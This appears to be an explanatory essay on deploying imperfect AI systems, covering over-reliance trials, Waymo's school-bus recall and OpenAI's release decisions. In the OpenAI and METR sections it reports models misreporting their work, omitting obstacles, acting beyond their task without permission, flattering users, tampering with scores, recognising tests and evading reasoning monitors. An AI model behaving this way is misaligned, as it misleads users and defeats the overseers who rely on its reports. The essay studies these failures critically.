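The researchers tested this by raising Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% halfway through a game of 150 rounds. Players did better if the new version made no new kinds of error. If it made errors on objects for which players had learned to trust Marvin, they did worse than players whose Marvin stayed at 80%.

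Updated models often make errors that the previous version did not. Bansal and colleagues trained one model to predict reoffending from 200 cases and another from 5,000. The AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.72, but the second model misjudged 28% of the cases that the first had got right. Developers can reduce new errors by penalising them during training, and the first reductions often cause little loss of accuracy. Before switching, a deployer can run both versions on old cases and tell reviewers where the new errors are.

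### Misjudging what a language model can do

People also guess how a model will do on one task from how it did on another. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 18,972 such guesses. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate.

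These guesses often assume that a model's abilities are correlated in the way a person's are. People who saw a model solve an economics problem became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but Llama 2 70B solved the economics problem and still got the arithmetic wrong. It also tracked the players' positions correctly in one soccer puzzle but failed on an almost identical one.

Vafa and colleagues then estimated how well people's expectations matched the results of eight models. If users relied on a model whenever they thought it more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 scored best. When errors were more serious and users required 99%, GPT-4 scored worst because its successes made people too confident about other questions. The gap was small, with GPT-4 scoring 0.379 and the best model 0.392. The study used a statistical model of people's beliefs and didn't observe anyone deploying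 GPT-4.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, reported a trial that observed 758 Boston Consulting Group employees at work. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) describes the published version. On a set of product development tasks, consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their work about 32% higher. For another task, they had to give brand strategy advice by combining spreadsheet data with clues in interview notes. GPT-4 handled the numbers but missed the crucial clue.

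| Group | Correct on the brand strategy task |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts | 60% |

Konrad and colleagues cite a 19-point drop, which is the average for the two groups that had AI. The group that had been taught about prompts did worst, so training people to use a model does not necessarily teach them when to distrust it.

The results for GPT-4 and Llama 2 are dated, since both models are several generations old. A current model might well find the clue in the interview notes, but newer trials suggest that people still often accept models' wrong answers.

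### Newer trials of over-reliance

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which doctors with AI training were free to ignore the model's recommendations. The 22 doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while another 22 who received some recommendations with deliberate errors scored 73.3%.

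Citations can make the problem worse. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors, nearly all dermatologists, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered alone, then saw the answer and sources from an AI system called CORA and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

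When CORA was wrong and a doctor had started with the right answer, the doctor kept that answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer. If at least one citation seemed to support it, the doctor kept the right answer in only 8 of 23 cases. The difference is very large, though the number of cases is small.

In the published counts, CORA's answer was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The doctors reviewing it gave the right final answer in 31 of those, so they caught about a third of its errors. In 67 other decisions, CORA was right and the doctors' final answer was wrong. CORA's own answers were right 87.5% of the time, about 5 percentage points more often than the doctors' final answers.

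That comparison probably overstates CORA's performance, because the questions came from public tests that may have been in its underlying model's training data. When the researchers used questions that were based on newer case reports and required written answers, CORA with a Llama 4 model was right only 62% of the time. But other trials support the same conclusion. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several, including one from 2026, in which doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

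A warning about a specific case can help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on tests and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors, with a wide range of uncertainty (1.4 to 13.9 points). The trial can't show whether the traffic light or the accuracy figure made the difference.

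Hiding the model's answer from reviewers may also help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) studied 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, the kind that Chow's rule would send to a person. The AI was wrong on 76. Seeing its top two answers helped people on the questions it got right, but did not meaningfully help on the ones it got wrong. This difference did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers.

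Human reviewers don't always over-rely on AI. In a trial of AI for examining lung tissue, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) counted 120 wrong predictions among 5,264 readings by pathologists. Pathologists did harm by adopting a wrong prediction in only 12 readings. They can see the evidence on the slide, which may make a wrong prediction easier to reject than a wrong answer with a convincing citation.

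### How many errors are left after review?

Suppose reviewers catch a share *d* of the errors they see and wrongly change a share *f* of the right answers. If the model gets a share *e* of the reviewed cases wrong, the error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Take the 1,000 cases with 50 errors again, and the well-calibrated score that sends 200 cases to review, including 42 of the errors:

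| Reviewers | Errors left if they review 200 cases | Errors left if they review all 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catch every error | 8 | 0 |
| Catch 60% of errors | 25 | 20 |
| Catch 60% and spoil 5% of right answers | 33 | 68 |

If reviewers like those in the bottom row check every case, more errors remain than the 50 the model made alone. These reviewers reduce errors only where the model is wrong more than 7.7% of the time. They therefore reduce errors in the 200 flagged cases, where the model is wrong 21% of the time, but add errors in the other 800, where it is wrong 1% of the time.

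Chow's threshold should therefore take the reviewers' performance into account. If an error costs 1,000 euros and a perfect review costs 20, the model may act alone above 98% confidence. If reviewers catch only 60% of errors, the threshold falls to 96.7%. If they also change 5% of right answers to wrong ones, it falls to about 89%. At 90% confidence, these reviewers are then not worth their cost, but the model is no safer than before, so the deployer may need to find better reviewers or do that work without the model.

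When review has several stages, the errors missed at each stage also add up. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on American food benefits, assumes that AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and that staff correct 80% of those, which removes 64% of detectable errors. If the AI can't detect a fifth of all errors, the share of all errors removed falls to 51%, unless staff also check cases that the AI did not flag.

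A short check can save more time overall than a complete one. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked financial summaries of nine figures each. Looking up a figure was counted as 3 minutes, and a missed error as 10 hours lost. Looking up one figure caught 32% of the faulty summaries, three caught 48%, and all nine caught every one. A complete check saves time compared with no check if more than 4.5% of summaries are faulty. But by the same numbers, looking up one figure saves the most time until about 6% are faulty. The reviewer was an AI, so people may do better or worse.

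Several AI reviewers together can catch more errors than one, though some errors escape them all. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and all the systems together found 93, but Litvak did not count false alarms. The seven errors that every system missed all involved deleted information. Reviewers of discharge letters could face the same difficulty, since a letter that leaves out a drug may still read well. They are more likely to notice the omission if they start from the patient's medication list and check that each drug appears in the letter.

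## Waymo and school buses: a failure that continued after its repair

In autumn 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, found out why some of its cars were driving past stopped school buses. It updated the software in every affected car within weeks, but its cars then passed more stopped school buses. At least one of these later cases followed a wrong answer from a remote worker. The US road safety regulator is still investigating why the problem continued.

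American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. The bus signals this with flashing red lights and a stop arm, a stop sign that folds out from its side.

### From the first video to the recall

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued past the stop arm. Waymo later said that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, and that the lights and stop sign were not visible.

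The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry on 17 October. It had only this one report, but it thought earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. The school district in Austin, Texas, which has cameras on all its buses, had already recorded several. By the end of October, it had recorded 12 illegal passes by Waymo cars.

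Waymo's engineers identified a cause that month. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote, the company designs its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way.

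On 30 October Waymo decided to send out a fix without waiting for its next regular release. It installed the fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 20 November the district's lawyers wrote to Waymo that the count had reached 19 violations (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, 2025). Five came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo reassured the district about its software updates.

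Those five do not prove that the fix failed. The last of the 19 was on 14 November, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, and some cars may not have had the new software by then. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported that Waymo received its 20th Austin citation on 1 December. That is stronger evidence, because every car had been running the new software for two weeks by then.

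Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which Waymo owned and had already updated, so the recall did not change how they drove.

### What the diagnosis left out

Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then, so at least seven of them were not among the 12.

The videos also suggest more than one kind of failure. The fault Waymo described made cars set off again too early after slowing or stopping. But in some of the Austin videos, a car drove past the bus's first stop arm and then stopped abruptly beside the bus, as if it had detected the signal too late. According to Education Week (2026), Atlanta's schools counted nine violations "since May 2025", so the problem may have begun before the August release.

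On 12 January 2026 the failure happened in another way. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency that investigates accidents. An empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The November fix dealt with cars that wrongly calculated they were in the way, so it would not have prevented this.

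The car presumably asked because its software could not tell whether the signals were on. Waymo seems to have suspected this kind of problem. In early December it had spent four hours testing two cars with seven of the district's buses. In February its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing that it was collecting data on different lighting patterns, according to The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026). Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, suspects instead that Waymo has moved too far towards a single large model that turns sensor data directly into driving decisions. Waymo says it uses a mixture of methods, and nobody has publicly confirmed either explanation for the later incidents.

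Austin's running count is the best public evidence of what the fix achieved. The last two figures come from School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* and The Texas Tribune (2026).

| Date | Violations since August 2025 | Stage of the repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 October 2025 | 12 | Waymo had not yet approved the fix |
| 14 November | 19 | Some cars may not have had the fix |
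| 1 December | 20 | All cars had it |
| Mid-January 2026 | 24 | Waymo had filed the recall and tested with the district's buses |
| Early March | 25 | |

Before the fix was complete, the district recorded about 1.5 violations a week. Over the next 13 or so school weeks it recorded six, or about 0.5 a week. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, chance would produce a fall that large less than 1% of the time. So the fix, perhaps together with later changes, probably prevented most violations in Austin, but not all.

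### The 2026 recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) puts this at almost three-quarters of the company's fleet. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported the fix complete. The agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026).

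In a query, NHTSA asks questions. This can lead it to demand a new or wider recall, but opening a query does not mean the agency has found that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents considerably even if most of them came after it, because the later period is much longer. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks from mid-September, when Waymo deployed the faulty software widely, to 17 November, and another 30 over the next 40 school weeks. Then 60% of the incidents would have come after the fix, although the weekly rate would have fallen by two-thirds.

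NHTSA's statement does not match Austin's public figures, which show 19 violations before the fix was complete and only six in the months after. The agency must have left out many of Austin's early cases or, more likely, counted later incidents from elsewhere. It also defines these incidents broadly. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a list of questions sent to Waymo, includes cases where a car passed a bus that was only starting to extend its stop arm.

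Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had "received no citations since March". This is compatible with NHTSA's statement if the later incidents happened between November and March, or if some did not lead to a citation. The first incident that Waymo linked to the original fault did not lead to a citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring. A lack of citations is good evidence in Austin, where every bus has cameras, but weaker where fewer buses have them.

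### The overall crash record

Waymo also publishes a comparison of its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas. The latest version covers about 271 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The last two columns below work backwards from the differences that Waymo reports:

| Type of crash | Reduction | Waymo's crashes | Expected from average human drivers |
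| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | about 3 | about 58 |
| Any airbag deployed | 82% | about 78 | about 435 |

The figures count every crash of these types, regardless of who was at fault. They come from Waymo, but WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers.

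One limit of the comparison, which Quartz (2026) notes, is that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Another is that the estimate rests on only about three serious crashes, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Deaths are rarer still, and even with none, 271 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed to show that a car is as safe as human drivers.

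This record doesn't reflect Waymo's problem with school buses because it counts only crashes, and none of the reported violations led to a collision. Even if one had seriously injured a child, Waymo's total would have risen from about three serious crashes to four, and the reduction would have fallen only from 95% to 93%.

The lack of collisions is only weak evidence that the violations were safe. Twenty-five violations without a collision are compatible with a collision risk as high as one in nine per violation. Figures for human drivers suggest that the risk of a death is far lower. NHTSA attributed 61 deaths between 2000 and 2023 to vehicles illegally passing school buses, or about 2.5 a year. Vehicles in Austin alone now pass illegally about 7,000 times a year. Even if those were the only cases in the country, fewer than one in 2,700 would end in a death. Too few Waymo cases are known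 to tell whether its cars are safer or more dangerous than human drivers when they pass a bus.

In December 2025 Waymo believed that its updated cars were already better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Whether they were is not clear from the public figures. Austin had sent about 6,700 citations to all drivers since August 2025, and Waymo's 19 were 0.3% of them. Waymo's cars did better than average only if they made up more than 0.3% of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered one, which would help to settle the question.

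### The request to stop during bus hours

In its letter of 20 November, the Austin district demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. The pause was to last until Waymo had made more thorough software changes and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped operating during those hours or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

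Waymo did not halt operations around schools as the district had asked. When a local television station asked whether it would agree to the request, Waymo said it believed its updates had meaningfully improved performance. District officials told Reuters in December that Waymo had refused, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Probing Reports of Waymos Illegally Passing School Buses 19 Times* (2025). The district repeated the request in January, after more violations, and Atlanta's schools made a similar one.

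The district had asked Waymo to pause for more than eight hours each school day, including both rush hours. Waymo would have lost a large part of its business on those days. Cummings called a pause "not a heavy lift" on the grounds that it would take only an hour and a half a day.

There is also a safety argument for continuing. By Waymo's figures, its cars have about 0.2 fewer serious-injury crashes per million miles than average human drivers. Suppose a pause from December to early March had moved a million miles of travel to human drivers and prevented all six of the later violations. It would have reduced serious injuries overall only if more than about one in 30 such violations seriously injured somebody. Judging by national figures on deaths, the true risk is probably lower.

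The argument was much weaker in early November. Waymo knew about the fault, was about to repair it, and still had unrepaired cars on the road. A pause from 30 October to 17 November would have covered 13 school days and about a fifth of the driving in the first example, and could have prevented up to seven violations. On the same assumptions, the pause would have been worthwhile if more than about one violation in 170 caused a serious injury.

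Both calculations assume that an average human driver replaces every Waymo trip, which is too generous to Waymo. The car that passed the bus on 12 January was empty, so if it had stayed off the road, a human driver might not have taken its place. The calculations also leave out who bears the risk. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that Waymo is gambling with children's lives and that "it is not their gamble to make".

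### What the four views would have advised

The Austin case shows that a company can find a real cause of a failure, repair every affected car, and still not end the failure. It can't settle which view is best, because nobody knows what would have happened if Waymo had paused there. It also can't show how often repairs fail, because successful repairs rarely make the news and many failures happen where no camera records them.

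People who want failures understood before deployment would have checked Waymo's explanation against every recorded violation. At least seven violations in Austin were not on Waymo's list, which was a reason to keep looking for other causes before calling the problem fixed. Understanding the failure also helped reduce violations, since Waymo could not have written its fix so quickly without knowing what to change.

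People who judge a system by measured outcomes would not have required Waymo to find the cause, but they would have wanted it to measure the share of stopped school buses that its cars passed, before and after the fix. The crash record could not show whether the fix worked. By the rule of three, showing that this share was below one in 1,000 would have taken about 3,000 encounters without a violation. The December tests were far too small for that. If each of the two cars had met a bus every five minutes, they would have completed 96 runs in four hours, and no violations in those runs would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 3%. Waymo could also have decided in advance to pause service during bus hours if any updated car passed a stopped bus. The violation on 1 December would then have triggered the pause.

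The district's request is close to what supporters of confinement would have advised. A car's operating domain can exclude certain times of day, and the district knew when its buses ran even though nobody knew all the causes of the failures. If the district had shared its routes and timetables, Waymo could have kept its cars off only the bus routes, and only while buses were running. That narrower limit might have been enough, at a lower cost to Waymo's business.

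Engineers who build systems to withstand any error would have made waiting the default. Once a car had stopped for a school bus, it would stay there until the stop arm folded away, and no single calculation or remote worker could release it early. This would probably have prevented the violation on 12 January, though it would have added a short delay. It would not help a car that fails to recognise the bus's signals, as may have happened in the videos where cars stopped too late, but keeping cars away from school buses works even then.

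## What companies report and how they decide

Waymo kept its cars on the road while no one yet knew all the reasons they passed stopped school buses. Companies that develop or use language models face a similar choice whenever they release a model or give it more authority. OpenAI has made three such decisions since 2025. It released one faulty model and withdrew it within days, shelved another before release, and released a third despite knowing the model had a fault.

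### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The automated tests before release had looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model felt that this one's behaviour was slightly off, but they worried mainly about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the good figures, despite the testers' unease.

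None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, so the company had no rate of it to consider. Yet its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from those the company wanted.

OpenAI offered a cause only afterwards. Willison quotes its first explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a fuller account, which it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says several changes looked beneficial separately but may have caused the problem together. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a reward in training. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

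OpenAI's A/B tests also used the same kind of rating as one of their measures. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test that counts approval, whether or not its answers have improved, so a larger A/B test would have had the same flaw.

OpenAI could withdraw the update without knowing the cause. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. Still, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even a few days could affect many people. A slower rollout would have affected fewer, but only if someone had been reading conversations as well as counting ratings.

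In May 2025 OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if the A/B results were good and the only evidence against the model was testers' impressions. Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block releases. This may help explain why it had released o3 that April even though the model hallucinated twice as often as o1 on the PersonQA benchmark.

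### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) in The Wall Street Journal. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become worse in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

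OpenAI knew more about these failures than it had known about GPT-4o's. Test results for the new model and its predecessor showed that the rates had risen, and OpenAI could describe the kinds of behaviour involved. Jain's reasons described what the model did but did not explain why. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) likewise reports high levels of deception and a failure to check back with users for directions.

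Concealing mistakes and exceeding the assigned task are more serious than ordinary errors because they weaken other safeguards. A reviewer who reads an agent's report will miss a mistake that the report conceals. A deployer who restricts an agent to a harmless task gets less protection if the agent goes beyond that task. Passwords and permissions that the agent cannot change would still restrict it, but many deployers also rely on instructions.

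OpenAI also had less to lose by holding the model back than a company with nothing else to sell. GPT-6 Astra was already available, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) mentions two cheaper models from the 6.1 series that OpenAI did release, Sol and Terra. So OpenAI gave up only the improvement the new model would have brought. It decided to work on the safety of future models instead of releasing this one, much as the pneumonia team chose not to use its neural network.

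### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released its next flagship in mid-November 2026 with a fault that it disclosed. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "Blocker Deception".

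Suppose a company asks an agent to summarise twelve monthly accounts, and the file for March is missing. The agent summarises the other eleven and doesn't mention the gap. A manager reading the summary could easily miss this, but a short program could catch it by comparing the list of files the agent opened with the list it was supposed to open. The company can write that program without knowing why the model doesn't report the problems it runs into.

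OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. Customers can also use the models in other products or build them into their own software, where those instructions may not apply. Those customers would have to write their own instructions and repeat the test.

Three other findings make the model harder to check. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the card as showing more signs than before that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises when it is being tested, and that it is better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI also found that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, so it had to adjust which high-risk requests the models refuse.

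Keverenge reports that some early testers saw the models get stuck in loops or stop before finishing a task. OpenAI responded that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, which would mean their reviews described a version that customers never received.

| Decision | Rate | Pattern | Cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o update: released, then withdrawn | Not measured before release | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off | Tentative account after withdrawal |
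| GPT-6.1 Astra: shelved | Worse than its predecessor | Misreported its actions and exceeded its task | Not part of the stated reasons |
| GPT-6.2 Astra: released with a partial remedy | Worse than GPT-6 Astra in two tests, similar in most | Left out obstacles to its work | Not needed for the remedy |

Outsiders cannot easily compare the last two decisions. GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both misled users about their work more often than GPT-6 Astra did, at least in some tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's omissions seem narrower, and OpenAI had found a way to reduce them. But OpenAI publishes system cards for major launches, so a model that never launches may not get one. Without GPT-6.1 Astra's results, customers cannot tell how large an increase in deception OpenAI considers too much.

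### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some model work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

In October, METR, the nonprofit evaluator that had caught o3 tampering with its scores, published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

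METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A reassuring result is weak evidence if the same methods would probably have given it anyway. Suppose a reader starts out 80% sure that the risk is low, and that the methods report "low" 95% of the time when this is true. If they also report "low" 60% of the time when the risk is high, a "low" result raises the reader's confidence only to 86%. If they would make that mistake just 5% of the time, it raises it to almost 99%. (These figures are invented, and METR gave no such probabilities.)

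METR's main reason for agreeing also won't hold for long. A deployer who trusts a model because it is too weak to do serious harm has to reconsider with each more capable version, even if every safeguard works as well as before.

### How companies build agents

Many of the companies that buy these models give them little freedom. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build AI agents. (This is a different group from Pan, Hong and Xie, who wrote about reliability engineering.) Their main results cover the 86 survey responses about systems that were in use or in a pilot. Respondents could skip questions, so some of the figures rest on far fewer answers:

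| Practice | Share | Number of answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent takes at most 10 steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 |
| The agent takes fewer than 5 steps | 47% | 60 |
| People check whether outputs are correct | 74% | 31 |
| Another language model judges outputs | 52% | 31 |
| Fixed rules check outputs | 42% | 31 |

Even if those 31 people were a random sample, the true share using human checks could plausibly be from 57% to 86%. Respondents could also choose more than one method, so the 74% is the share who use human checks, though Pan and colleagues describe it as the share who depend primarily on them.

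The sample was also not random, because the researchers recruited respondents through events, an online course and their professional networks, and some interviewees through existing contacts. Some companies did not let their teams take part. The data also date from April to November 2025, when models were much weaker than they are now. Pan and colleagues present the results as evidence of how teams approach deployment, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

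Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed limited their agents to a fixed sequence of tasks. One agent, which helps clinicians get insurance approval, always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and then identifies risks. It decides how to do each step but cannot change the sequence. Another, which investigates faults in computer systems, can read data and write a report for engineers but cannot change anything.

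Short runs also give errors less chance to build up. An agent that succeeds at 95% of steps completes only about a third of 20-step tasks, but it gets through five steps without an error 77% of the time. A person who checks after five steps will usually find nothing wrong, and will have less work to examine if there is an error.

Many of the teams had no way to map their agents' failures. Fifteen of the 20 had no benchmark (a set of tasks with expected answers) and relied instead on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Some had to pay experts to write test cases because no public data existed. The insurance team often learned of a mistake only when it led to a financial loss or delayed a patient's approval.

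Two teams reviewed answers more selectively. A second model scored its confidence in each answer, and experts checked the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. If the scores are a poor guide to accuracy, the random sample is the more important check, because it can reveal errors in answers that scored high.

Some teams also kept old models running after better ones came out, because an upgrade could break instructions and tests that depended on how the old model behaved.

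### Fewer companies plan to rely on automated checks alone

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes two more recent surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat on how many companies let agents change live software or systems without human review, relying only on automated tests. In July 2026, 75% of respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents said their organisations allowed this for some changes or were preparing to within a year. In August the figure was 56%.

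The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them from organisations that use such agents. The 56% is the 32% who already allowed some low-risk changes plus the 24% who were still building towards doing so, so most of these organisations did not yet allow any. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

Differences in who answered probably explain part of such a large fall in one month. Each survey used a different group of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. In August, 53% of respondents had the final say over AI purchases, compared with 44% in the other survey. That difference alone does not explain the fall, because the share fell even further among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%. But the two groups may have differed in other ways, and neither represents companies in general.

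The August survey also found that 61% of organisations that test before deployment had, at least once in the previous year, seen a model or agent pass those tests and then cause a failure that customers saw. This figure does not account for how many features each organisation had released, so it may be less serious than it sounds. If an organisation releases 50 features and each has a 2% chance of such a failure, it has a 64% chance of at least one.

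The share of companies using OpenAI's evaluation tools for automated testing rose from 31% to 59% between the two surveys, though fewer were willing to base decisions on test results alone.

### What the documentation gives a buyer

Recent system cards include more information than the o3 card did about the pattern of a model's failures, but mostly for certain kinds of failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about 23 pages on alignment, with separate tests for situations such as coding, a broken search tool and realistic work environments, so a buyer can see where the model tends to deceive users or ignore restrictions. Another 27 or so pages cover how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning.

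About one page covers hallucinations, including the model's performance on cases that users had flagged. These cases help check whether a new model still makes errors that people noticed in an old one. They cannot show how often it makes errors that nobody notices, or which subjects a hospital or bank should not use it for.

It can also be hard to establish how a test was run. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI did not always properly explain in the GPT-6 Astra card how it had run its evaluations. When OpenAI announced the model, it reported the highest score at any effort setting for each test. If the model scored best on one test at high effort and on another at medium, a customer who uses a single setting will not get both results.

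Documentation for clinical models has had larger gaps. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022) compared the documents that Epic, the maker of the sepsis model, gave hospitals for 12 of its models with 220 items from 15 reporting guidelines. The median document covered 39% of the items that applied to it. Public documents for American AI devices also contain little about later performance, and in one review only 9% of them included a prospective study for monitoring the device after sale.

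European law will require more for some uses. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or triage emergency patients. Article 13 requires instructions that tell deployers:

- what the system is for, and how accurate it was in testing;
- any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy or create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights;
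- where appropriate, how it performs for specific groups of people;
- what human oversight it needs.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Providers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it. They must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the Act suggests using backups and fail-safe plans to do this.

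These articles therefore require the provider to report a rate and whatever it knows or could foresee about the pattern, but not to find the cause. Article 13 requires information that helps explain the system's output only "where applicable". The Act sets no general maximum error rate, so a deployer has to decide whether the stated accuracy is good enough.

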